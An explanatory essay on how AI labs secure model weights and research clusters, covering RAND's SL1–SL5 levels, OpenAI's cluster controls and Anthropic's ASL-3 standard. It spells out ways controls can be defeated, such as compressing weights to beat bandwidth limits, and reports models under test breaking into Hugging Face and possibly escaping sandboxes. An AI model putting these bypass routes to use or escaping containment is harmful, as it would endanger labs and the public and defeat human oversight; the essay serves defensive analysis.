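# How AI labs secure their research infrastructure, and what publishing about it accomplishes

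## What do AI labs have to protect, and against whom?

A research cluster is the network of computers on which an AI lab trains new models and runs experiments on them. It consists of thousands of specialised processors, a great deal of storage, and software that divides the machines among researchers' jobs. Once finished, a model also runs on a separate system that answers customers' questions. Labs guard the cluster because it holds their newest models before they are released, along with much of the knowledge that went into making them.

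### What the cluster holds

The most valuable thing on a cluster is usually a set of files containing a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who copies those files and has suitable hardware can run the model without its developer's help or knowledge. RAND, an American policy research institute with long ties to national security work, published a study of how to protect these files, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Much of the later discussion of lab security uses the study's terms.

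RAND started with weights largely for economic reasons. Training takes computing power, data and accumulated know-how, and RAND cited reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights gets the product of all that, and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is the structure that the weights fit into, and the thief may be able to infer it from the files. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

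A thief with a copy of a model's weights can use the model in ways a paying customer can't. Customers send text to the developer's computers and get text back, so the developer can log their requests, refuse dangerous ones and close their accounts. A thief can run the model on other computers, without those controls, and train it further to suit their own purposes. The developer has no way to call the copy back.

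A company can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models this way since at least late 2024. Distillation produces an imitation, which the copier still has to pay to train. Security on the research cluster does little against it, because the requests arrive through the service that customers use.

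The potential harm from theft of the original model grew in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anyone who stole such a model might be able to rediscover what the two companies are withholding.

Clusters also hold algorithmic insights, training data and credentials that are worth stealing. Algorithmic insights are the methods that make a model better or cheaper to train. Training data matters somewhat less because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so RAND judged that developers have less exclusive control over it. Credentials are the passwords, keys and service accounts that people and programs use to log in, and they are worth stealing mainly because they give access to everything else.

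### Why research machines are hard to lock down

Almost every program on a research cluster is unfamiliar to its administrators, because researchers write and change code daily. A company's payroll system runs the same few programs every day, so administrators can approve those, block the rest and treat anything unfamiliar as an alarm. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) cites the variety of code on research systems as the reason they pose an unusual security problem. It adds that researchers need enough access to stay productive, and that some work needs exceptions to the rules, with other controls to compensate.

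Software is another weak point because most AI development depends on open-source packages that outsiders maintain. An attacker who corrupts one of these packages gets code onto the cluster without breaking in. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), security experts rated such attacks as highly feasible even for weak attackers. The study also points out that research teams often put working software and easy collaboration ahead of prompt patching.

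The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed for its 2024 study disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Most work with a model does not require reading the raw files, so RAND suggests, as a partial solution, an interface through which researchers can run and test a model but cannot easily copy it. In a later talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though she expected labs to confine them to data centres.

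### The attackers, from amateurs to states

RAND sorted attackers by what they can put into a single operation, because the same group may devote far more effort to one target than to another.

The least capable attackers are amateurs, each working alone with some security knowledge, several days and up to $1,000. A capable professional working alone might spend several weeks and up to $10,000, mostly on whichever target looks easiest. Criminal syndicates can field ten experienced people for several months with a budget of up to $1 million. RAND puts insiders in the same class as the syndicates because it judged that defending against either takes a comparable investment. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime group but already has a working login.

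States make up the top two classes. A standard operation by a leading intelligence service involves about 100 specialists for a year and up to $10 million, with legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimated that the most capable countries can run more than 100 of these operations a year. For a few top priorities, a state might commit 1,000 people for several years and up to $1 billion.

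The figures date from 2024 and are probably out of date at the lower end. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that AI is making sophisticated hacking cheaper and more accessible. If they are right, one professional can now do some of what RAND expected of a team of ten. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nonetheless reprinted the 2024 definitions unchanged in July 2026. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that a small security company, Hacktron, took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts that same month. This was far short of access to the model weights, but Hacktron did it without the resources of an intelligence service.

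There is much less public evidence about attacks by states. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of public incidents will understate the threat by an unknown amount.

### When the model is the intruder

Labs now have to count the models they are testing, as well as people, among the possible attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

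A model under test already runs inside the lab's defences. Labs train models to write and run code, so their clusters run programs that no human has read. These programs normally run in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code, but a model that is good at finding software flaws may find one in the sandbox itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that runs model-written code, and it admits that tightening its research environments caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research.

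Defences against thieves and defences against models overlap a good deal, since both limit what a program on the cluster can reach and what can leave it. But a lab could guard its weight files perfectly and do nothing to stop a model from attacking another company over the internet.

### RAND's five levels for weights

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop one of its five classes of attacker. It also listed the minimum measures its experts would expect to find at each level. The levels are cumulative, so an SL3 system also has every measure from SL1 and SL2.

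| Level | Meant to stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login; least privilege (each person or program gets only the access its task needs); access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; logs of all sensitive actions; outside security reviews |
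| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying of weights; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; protection of weights even while in use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely disconnected network, except for models in production use; protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

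The number of layers doubles at the higher levels because RAND assumed that states have a stock of zero-days, software flaws still unknown to the maker, so any single layer may fail without warning. SL2 does not account for insiders at all, even though RAND called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers each level is meant to stop, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are best read as targets, with a list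 of measures that informed people think would help. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that security reviews put both companies at or just below SL3, so the boundary between SL3 and SL4 matters most at present.

Behind the levels stands a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or distinct techniques for getting at the weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories are what most people would call hacking:

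- running unauthorised code on a machine
- stealing or guessing someone's login
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for instance by finding a forgotten and poorly guarded second copy

The other five go well beyond that. They cover attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers; eavesdropping, including on signals that equipment gives off; physical intrusion, up to armed break-in and military takeover; compromising suppliers; and human intelligence, which means bribery, extortion or getting a spy hired.

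RAND found real-world precedents for the vast majority of the vectors. For the rest, it relied on experts' testimony or their judgement that an attack was likely to emerge. The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. They judged eight likely infeasible for any attacker short of a state but feasible for states, so a lab that plans only for criminals may never consider them. Many of the vectors also work independently of one another. Excellent software security does not help if an employee takes a bribe, and RAND warned that spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another.

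### Know-how that does not fit in a file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, extended the scheme to algorithmic insights in July 2026. They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain each year. A stolen model is useful at once but newer models will overtake it, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The method is worth much less to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though such a thief could still sell it to someone who has them.

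Weights are easier to protect than insights because of their size. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice. Some of the field's best ideas take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A lab can also require that weights stay on servers, which removes whole categories of attack on laptops and other devices. It cannot confine an idea to servers in the same way, because the idea exists in code, design documents, slides and messages, and in the memory of everyone who worked on it, including people who have since left.

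The 2026 catalogue has 44 vectors in the same nine categories. RAND counts 38 as inherited and six as new:

- surveillance from outside
- surveillance from inside
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
- former employees
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away

The list matches the 2024 list less closely than the arithmetic suggests. For example, password cracking and distillation no longer have their own entries, while leaks through AI coding assistants and seduction now do. No entry describes a model that steals secrets on its own initiative, although the researchers had a category for that scenario when they analysed the workshop discussions.

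The experts worried most about human intelligence operations. They also thought even amateurs could use several attack routes, including exposed credentials and badly configured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

The five insight levels match the same five classes of attacker and add to suitable protection for the weights. Level 1 adds little to ordinary good practice. From level 2 upwards the main tool is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. At level 2 this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 makes the compartments formal and adds sensitivity labels on documents, monitoring of staff behaviour and a ban on personal devices for research. At level 4 the lab separates compartments cryptographically, requires two people for access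 to the most sensitive material, restricts foreign travel and stops using AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. At level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments or work remotely on the protected insights, and the lab provides living quarters on site.

Restrictions like these would hurt research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The participants did not really dispute this harm or the threat, but they differed over whether a given organisation's secrets were worth so much disruption. RAND consulted 20 experts, mostly in security, and listed only one under AI research, so the study is a better guide to what would stop an attacker than to what a research team could tolerate. RAND leaves the choice of security level to the labs, and a lab may choose different levels for its weights and its insights. In RAND's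 example, a company protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

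## What did OpenAI publish about its research clusters, and what does each control do?

In June 2024 OpenAI published an outline of how it secured the clusters on which it trained its most capable models. OpenAI called the outline a snapshot, and it revised the design in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face. The outline is still useful because OpenAI named many of the products it used and some of the rules it applied, so an outsider can work out which attacks each control was likely to stop.

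OpenAI wanted to protect unreleased weights above all, then algorithmic secrets and other sensitive material used in building models. It said much less about potential attackers, mentioning unauthorised access from inside the company and hijacked employee accounts, but not criminal groups or intelligence services. Because OpenAI didn't name an attacker, readers can't tell from the post which of RAND's levels it was aiming for.

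### Getting in and running a job

OpenAI built its research clusters on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and ran them with Kubernetes, open-source software that divides a cluster's machines among jobs. Each job runs in one or more containers, which hold a program and the files it needs.

People log in through Azure Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. It assesses how risky a login looks and flags unusual ones, such as a login from a country where the employee has never worked. These checks work against thieves who have stolen a password, but do little against an employee who logs in from the usual laptop at the usual hour and then copies data. After a login, the user's computer stores an authentication token so the user doesn't have to keep retyping the password. A thief who copies the token may be able to skip both the password and the second login factor. OpenAI lists tokens among Entra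 ID's features but doesn't explain how it stops thieves from reusing them.

Inside the cluster, Kubernetes gives each user and each job a role that lists what its holder may do. A researcher's role might allow starting jobs in one project but not reading another team's passwords. This limits how far an intruder can get from a single hijacked account or job, but only if administrators write the roles well. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises them to look for ways a user could turn modest permissions into larger ones.

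A role determines whether someone may submit a job, but the job itself may still be dangerous. Admission controllers intercept each request to Kubernetes and can reject or alter it before anything runs. For example, a thief who has taken over a researcher's account might submit a "privileged" container to gain control of the underlying machine. According to the Kubernetes project's *Security* pages, such containers disable most security mechanisms, so a rule against them blocks an easy way to get from the container to the machine.

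The project publishes three model policies, called Privileged, Baseline and Restricted. OpenAI says its own rules set "a security baseline" for container privileges and network access, which may or may not refer to the Baseline policy. This matters because only the Restricted policy stops a container from running as root, the account with full administrative rights.

For some higher-risk jobs, OpenAI added gVisor, open-source software that puts another barrier around a container. Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use system calls to have the kernel open files, send data and do other tasks. If the kernel has a bug, a malicious program can use a specially crafted call to take over the machine and everyone else's jobs on it. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a flaw that a program could exploit by running several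 threads at once until it gained control of system memory.

gVisor gives each sandbox a kernel of its own, called the Sentry. The Sentry answers the program's system calls itself and makes only a small, fixed set of calls to the real kernel. A separate process, the Gofer, controls access to files. An attacker therefore has to break the Sentry and then find a second bug that the Sentry's few permitted calls can reach.

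gVisor does not support every program and makes each system call slower, which is probably why OpenAI did not use it everywhere. It also leaves some kinds of attack to other defences. Its developers rely on the host machine to deal with hardware flaws, and they point out that an attacker who can reach a vulnerable service over the network does not need to escape from the container. OpenAI did not say which jobs it counted as higher-risk, so a reader can't tell whether code written by models always ran inside gVisor.

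### Getting data out

Researchers reached the clusters through a VPN, an encrypted connection into a private network. OpenAI blocked outbound traffic by default, except to an allowlist of approved destinations.

The rule is aimed at the last stage of a theft, when an intruder who has code running on the cluster and has found the weights tries to send them out. A connection to the intruder's own server will fail. The rule also hampers malware that needs instructions from outside.

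If the list of allowed destinations includes a service where anyone can open an account, such as a public file host, a thief can upload stolen files to an account there and the network will allow it. OpenAI tried to keep the list short by using private links, which connect the cluster to a cloud service without crossing the public internet. A storage system reached this way needs no entry on the list and is harder for attackers to reach from outside. OpenAI describes limits on where data may go but does not mention any on how much may leave.

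### Passwords and build pipelines

Programs need credentials too, and developers under time pressure often paste a password or key into their code, where anyone who can read the code can take it. OpenAI kept credentials in key management services, which release them only to authorised people and jobs. An intruder who reads a researcher's code therefore won't find credentials in it, but one who controls an authorised job can still request them from the service.

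The last layer protects the other layers from tampering. OpenAI's infrastructure teams changed the clusters through pipelines, which are automated systems that test and install new code. Pipelines need powerful credentials, so a thief who controlled one could rewrite the network rules instead of looking for a way around them. OpenAI restricted who could create, open or start these pipelines and who could access the machines that ran them. More than one person had to approve code before it reached the branch the company deployed from.

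OpenAI also kept the cluster's settings in files, and the pipeline enforced them on every change, usually several times a day. If someone opened a hole in the firewall by hand, the next run would probably close it. These controls apply to the code that configures the clusters. OpenAI describes no comparable review of the code that researchers run on them, and such a review would be hard to impose because experiments change daily.

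### A request for unreleased weights

Suppose a researcher wants to test an unreleased model but doesn't have permission to open the storage account that holds its weights. She logs in through Entra ID and goes to AccessManager, OpenAI's internal service for managing permissions. When she searches for the storage account, GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, suggests roles that would give her access.

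In a large company, finding the exact permission for a task is tedious, so people ask for a broad role that is sure to work and then keep it for years. Anyone who later steals their login gets everything that role covers. If GPT-4 suggests a role that opens only the one storage account a researcher needs, someone who steals the researcher's login gets much less access. The researcher still decides which role to request, and the people who approve the request have another chance to notice a bad choice.

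AccessManager then applies the policy for that role, which determines who must approve the request. For storage that contains weights, OpenAI requires approval from more than one person. If they approve, the researcher gets access for a set period, but she still has to authenticate to the storage through Azure. She loses access when the period ends unless she renews it.

If a thief steals her login while she has no such grant, the thief can't read the weights without filing a request in her name, which the approvers might well ask her about. A dishonest employee faces much the same obstacle and would need to deceive or recruit colleagues. Expiry also keeps permissions from piling up. Without it, an account that someone has held for five years may give access to almost anything.

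The approval process is much weaker against someone with a good reason to request access. A researcher who needs the weights for her work but also intends to sell them will still be approved. A thief who has taken over her account can wait for that approval and then use her access. After that, only the limits on outgoing traffic and whatever monitoring OpenAI has could stop either of them.

OpenAI does not say how many people must approve a request, whether they may all belong to the requester's own team, how long a grant lasts or what renewal involves, so it is hard to judge how strict the process is. If renewal takes one click, expiry adds little protection. Approvers who see dozens of requests a week may stop reading them. OpenAI also does not mention the kind of copy-resistant interface that RAND suggests, and the grant it describes is for the storage itself.

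### What the wording supports

OpenAI says its protections for weights "may include" four measures: approval by several people, private links to storage, control of outgoing traffic, and detection. All four seem to have existed in June 2024. Although "may" alone doesn't commit the company to any of them, OpenAI describes each in the present tense and states the approval rule without a hedge in its account of AccessManager.

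All four controls may not have applied to every copy of every model. OpenAI describes a "series" of research environments and requires approvals for storage with "sensitive" weights, but it never defines "sensitive". The approval rule may not have covered old or small models, or early checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), although a late checkpoint can be nearly as valuable as the finished model.

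OpenAI also allows exceptions with compensating controls. For example, a team that needs open internet access might get it on machines that hold no weights. Admitting this makes the rest of the post more believable, because it would be hard to believe a research organisation that claimed to have no exceptions. But it also means that no rule in the post is absolute. OpenAI didn't publish how many exceptions there were, who approved them or whether they ever ended. An attacker needs only one badly guarded exception, so the strength of the blocking rule depends a good deal on exceptions that nobody outside OpenAI can check.

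OpenAI says that it has a "mosaic" of detection controls and that it has "intentionally withheld" the details. That secrecy may be justified, but it leaves a large gap in what readers know. As the example of the dishonest researcher shows, detection has to catch the people whom the approval process lets through. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would notice a large copy within minutes or within months, or whether anyone would be on duty to stop it.

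OpenAI says that a "leading third-party security consultancy" carried out a penetration test of the research environment, meaning that it paid outsiders to try to break in. It doesn't name the firm. The statement is evidence that someone outside the company tried at least once, but OpenAI doesn't give the test's date, scope or results. The scope matters because such a test can be anything from a short scan from the internet to a months-long campaign that starts from an employee's laptop. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it fixed any problems the testers found.

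The post doesn't cite a certification in place of those details. OpenAI said it was still "exploring" compliance schemes for the research environment because existing standards needed some customising to fit the protection of weights. As of June 2024, the public evidence for these controls came from OpenAI's own description of them.

### Six measures for the future

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) had described what the company thought existing controls could not do. It argued that weights are hard to protect because they are useful only when they are online. The organisations that issue the internet's root certificates, on which secure connections to websites depend, can keep their most important keys on a guarded, disconnected machine, and cryptocurrency owners can do something similar. But a model has to be decrypted and loaded onto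 a connected system before it can answer a question or be trained further, and anyone who takes over that system may be able to steal it.

OpenAI called for six measures, and the June post shows how far the research clusters had got with each.

| Measure | What OpenAI called for in May 2024 | What it described in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing | Weights that stay encrypted until they reach an authorised chip | Nothing |
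| Network and tenant isolation | Systems that can work offline; weights out of reach of the cloud provider's staff and other customers | Outgoing traffic blocked by default; private links; nothing about the provider's staff |
| Data-centre security | Two-person rules; bans on carrying storage devices in or out; research on remote "kill switches" | Nothing |
| Audits | Standards written for AI systems | An early look at possible standards |
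| AI for defence | Models that help security teams with their work | GPT-4's role suggestions |
| Resilience and research | Overlapping controls; research into how to break them | Overlapping controls; internal and external test attacks |

Trusted computing would hinder a thief the most. In the design OpenAI sketched, a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, carries a cryptographic identity and can prove that it is genuine and unaltered. The developer encrypts the weights so that only chosen GPUs can decrypt them. An intruder who controls the storage system, or even the computer that houses the GPU, could then copy the file but not use it anywhere else. RAND expects something like this at SL4. OpenAI warned that versions for GPUs were only just reaching the market and that the equivalent for ordinary processors had a history of security flaws.

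The demand for isolation from the cloud provider points to a weakness in the June design. OpenAI wanted assurance that neither Microsoft's engineers nor a spy using their credentials could reach the weights, but Azure supplied the identity checks, the storage, the login to that storage and the private links. A deep enough compromise of Azure could weaken all of these layers at once. AccessManager and OpenAI's own detection tools would remain, though it is unclear how independent they were of Azure.

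OpenAI was also skeptical of the "airgap", the complete physical separation of a network that RAND puts at the top of its scale. It called the term "underspecified" and argued that managing the machines always requires some kind of access. It preferred flexible isolation that would let the most sensitive jobs run without internet access.

### What OpenAI added in 2025

OpenAI's statements in 2025 cover more of the company and give less detail about the clusters. *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) says that the security firm SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's "corporate, cloud and production environments". The research clusters may fall under "cloud", but OpenAI does not say so, and nothing identifies SpecterOps as the unnamed consultancy of 2024. OpenAI also raised its top reward for outsiders who report security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 and said that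 AI agents now helped its staff detect and respond to attacks. For Stargate, its programme of new data centres, it promised hardware-backed security and "zero trust", the principle that a request gets no special trust for coming from inside the network.

In April 2025 OpenAI put security requirements into its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy for models that could cause severe harm. Much of the list matches the 2024 design, including least privilege, isolation of jobs and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. The framework adds round-the-clock monitoring of security logs and includes research systems among those OpenAI should test by simulated attack. Its wording on access to models is looser. Under the June 2024 design, access to storage with weights "requires" approval by more than one person, whereas under the framework access to a model "may require additional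 approvals". OpenAI may have kept the stricter rule in practice, but the framework doesn't require it.

The timing of the requirements matters more for research clusters. A model that reaches the framework's "High" level of capability must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, but only the next level, "Critical", also requires safeguards during development. Read literally, this could let a High model sit unreleased on a research cluster for months without those safeguards. OpenAI probably did not work that way, since it called unreleased weights its most important asset, but the framework does not rule it out.

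AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the security appendix consists mostly of principles, such as least privilege and zero trust, that make it hard to judge how secure a company is. The objection is fair, because almost any large company could claim to follow these principles, and the list doesn't specify how well-funded an attacker the controls are meant to stop or include any measurable results. OpenAI did commit to publishing summaries of its audit findings, which would help if they were specific.

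That summer OpenAI expected its next models to reach the High level in biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) covers the security of weights in one short paragraph, which lists access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing traffic, monitoring, and a programme to deal with insider risk. The insider programme is new compared with 2024, but OpenAI does not explain how it works. A month later OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety report for a product that browses the web and carries out tasks, repeated the paragraph almost word for word. The critic behind the website AI Safety Claims Analysis complained in a review of that report, also titled *ChatGPT Agent*, that OpenAI had not said whether it claimed to meet its own standard for High models. The critic added that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

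OpenAI made a firmer promise to governments under OpenAI for Countries, its programme to help other states build AI infrastructure. In an undated paper on the programme's security, OpenAI said that no person or organisation would gain access to its information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval, and that it would continuously oversee everyone who had access. It also accepted that some advanced models might be too risky for certain locations and promised to evaluate the risks before each deployment. The paper does not describe the approval process.

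The most informative account of 2025 came from the Financial Times, which reported in July, citing unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had tightened its internal secrecy. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the company had introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, stricter vetting of staff and "tenting", under which only people admitted to a project may see its code and data or discuss it. For example, staff working on the o1 model, known inside the company as Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had clearance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

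Tenting addresses a gap in the controls OpenAI described in its 2024 posts. The company listed algorithmic secrets among the things it protected, but nearly all of those controls guard files and machines, and none would stop an engineer from explaining a method in conversation. RAND's 2026 scheme for insights classes formal compartments of this kind as a level 3 measure. RAND also predicted the drawback, which OpenAI's staff seem to have experienced. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though the company later began to admit people to particular parts of a project.

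OpenAI had described blocking outgoing internet connections by default a year before the newspaper reported it as new. The company may have since extended the block from its research clusters to more of its systems. SiliconANGLE links the acceleration to DeepSeek's alleged distillation of ChatGPT, but fingerprint scanners and tenting do nothing to prevent distillation. It also reports that OpenAI had "air-gapped" parts of its infrastructure to keep critical data physically isolated from outside networks, which goes further than the flexible isolation the company preferred in 2024.

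An undated job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, suggests that OpenAI wants to extend AccessManager to AI agents as well as people, across several cloud providers. Agents would have narrow permissions that expire, and could not share credentials. The new manager would also "replace broad standing privilege", meaning wide access that people or programs hold all the time. AccessManager's expiring grants and role suggestions were meant to reduce such access, but OpenAI evidently still had some when it wrote the advertisement.

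## What has Anthropic published, and how does limiting outbound traffic protect weights?

In May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic published its main account of how it protects model weights. Unlike OpenAI a year earlier, it named the attackers it was trying to stop. It also described a control OpenAI had not mentioned, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In a series of risk reports in 2026, Anthropic added some detail and admitted several gaps.

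Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) grew out of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without matching protections. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, has one standard for preventing misuse by customers and another, the ASL-3 Security Standard, for preventing theft of the weights. Anthropic adopted both for Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed either, but it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

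The standard covers only weights because of this concern. A thief could query a stolen copy without Anthropic's filters for as long as a weapons project required. Anthropic says its wider security programme also protects customer data and other intellectual property, but the standard does not cover algorithmic insights.

### Attackers in and out of scope

The standard is meant to stop most attackers, including hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. It also covers state-sponsored hackers who attack many targets at once with known techniques. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated" insiders.

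Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, which makes the term misleading. It covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access, so a skilled hacker in the sales department without such access would count as basic. The ASL-3 standard therefore does not cover a researcher who needs the weights for her work and secretly plans to sell them. RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates, so ASL-3 covers only part of what RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. Critics have also disputed whether Anthropic met its own standard.

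Anthropic said it left out states because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. That is plausible for biological weapons, since a major state can already hire trained biologists. But a state might also want the weights for hacking, or to avoid the cost of training a similar model, and this reasoning doesn't cover either motive.

### More than 100 controls

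To choose its controls, Anthropic worked through six routes of attack. Four are ways to get in, through staff devices, suppliers, cloud systems, or physical means such as burglary or coercing an employee. The other two are turning limited access into wider access and getting the data out. Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls against these attacks. It describes four of them at some length and lists others in groups.

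| Group | Purpose | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeters and access | Keep unauthorised people away from weights | Separate network segments; hardware login keys; sessions that time out; restricted storage locations |
| Lifecycle security | Keep tampered hardware and software out | Vetted suppliers; scans of outside software; signatures on finished software |
| Monitoring | Notice an intruder | Central logs; automatic alerts; decoy systems |
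| Resourcing | Employ enough security staff | 5.2% of employees in security or "security-adjacent" roles |
| Audits | Check the design and operation of the controls | Certifications; penetration tests; rewards for reporting flaws |

The evidence on staffing and audits is thin. The standard expected roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security, so Anthropic barely met it, and Anthropic didn't define "security-adjacent". Certifications such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 show that an auditor found an orderly security programme, but not that it would stop a criminal gang from stealing the weights. Anthropic says outside auditors also reviewed an early version of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but it did not name the auditors or publish their findings. It requires partners that run its models to have equivalent controls, but doesn't explain how it checks.

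Two-party control resembles the approval system that OpenAI described, including access that expires automatically. An employee who wants access to weights must also log in with a physical security key and write a justification, and a second person must approve the request when it is made. The security team has fewer accounts to watch because fewer have live access at any moment. But Anthropic defines every employee who can make such a request as a sophisticated insider, so within the scope of the standard, the rule mainly defends against outsiders who have hijacked an employee's account.

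Binary allowlisting means that a staff computer runs only programs the company has approved. Traditional antivirus software looks for known malware and can miss something new, whereas an allowlist blocks new malware because nobody has approved it. Anthropic claims only that this control, together with its detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". More skilled attackers often misuse programs that are already on the list. For example, if the company has approved the programming language Python, an attacker may be able to use it to run a malicious script. Anthropic applies the rule to employees' devices. It would be impractical on a cluster, where researchers' code changes constantly.

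Change management protects the security controls themselves from tampering, as do OpenAI's rules for its pipelines. For code connected with weights and security systems, Anthropic requires extra review of some changes and makes particular teams responsible for the most important files. Developers must also sign each change cryptographically, so a thief with only a stolen password can't pass off code as an employee's. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but a model reviewing code written by another copy of itself may miss the same mistakes the other copy missed.

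### Limiting how fast data can leave

Anthropic presents most of its controls as established good practice but describes one, its limits on outgoing bandwidth, as "more unique, experimental". RAND's 2024 study had already included hardware limits on how fast data can leave among its measures for SL4.

A bandwidth limit restricts how much data may leave in a given time, unlike OpenAI's list of approved destinations, which restricts where data may go. The limit helps protect weights because the files are so large, but a password or a design document would get through any workable limit in a moment.

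The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the permitted rate. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, a connection of 10 gigabits per second (1.25 gigabytes per second) can copy them in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. With a limit of 1 gigabyte per hour, the same copy takes 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. These figures are examples, since Anthropic has not published its limits.

A thief can get the weights out sooner by compressing them first. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the files a quarter of the size, often with only a modest loss of quality.

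| Permitted rate | Time for 2 terabytes | Time after fourfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 gigabytes per hour | 20 hours | 5 hours |
| 10 gigabytes per hour | 8 days | 2 days |
| 1 gigabyte per hour | 83 days | 21 days |

A thief who needs 27 minutes may finish before anyone has read the first alert, but one who needs 83 days has to keep access to the network while staff change passwords, install updates and look through logs. If the thief tries to exceed the limit, the unusual traffic may set off an alarm, and security systems can then block it.

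The value of the delay depends on how well the defenders can detect intruders. If they have a 5% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the chance that it stays hidden for *n* days is 0.95 to the power *n*. That is about 1% over 83 days but 34% over 21 days, so compression helps the thief a great deal. If nobody is watching, the limit only postpones the loss. The calculation also somewhat overstates the chance of detection because it treats each day as independent, whereas an intruder who has gone unnoticed for a month has probably found a route that nobody checks.

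Limiting outbound traffic is attractive because it could still work after most other controls have failed. Anthropic expects that limits will eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult "even if an attacker has compromised our systems significantly otherwise". That protection depends on the attacker being unable to raise the limit. If the cluster's ordinary administrators control the limit in software, an attacker who hijacks one of their accounts can raise it, which is a good reason to enforce the limit in hardware, as RAND asked. Anthropic doesn't say what enforces its limits or who can change them.

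A thief could also avoid the limited connection, for instance by carrying out a disk. Or they could copy the weights to a storage account without a limit on outbound traffic and download them from there, so the rules on where employees may store weights are important.

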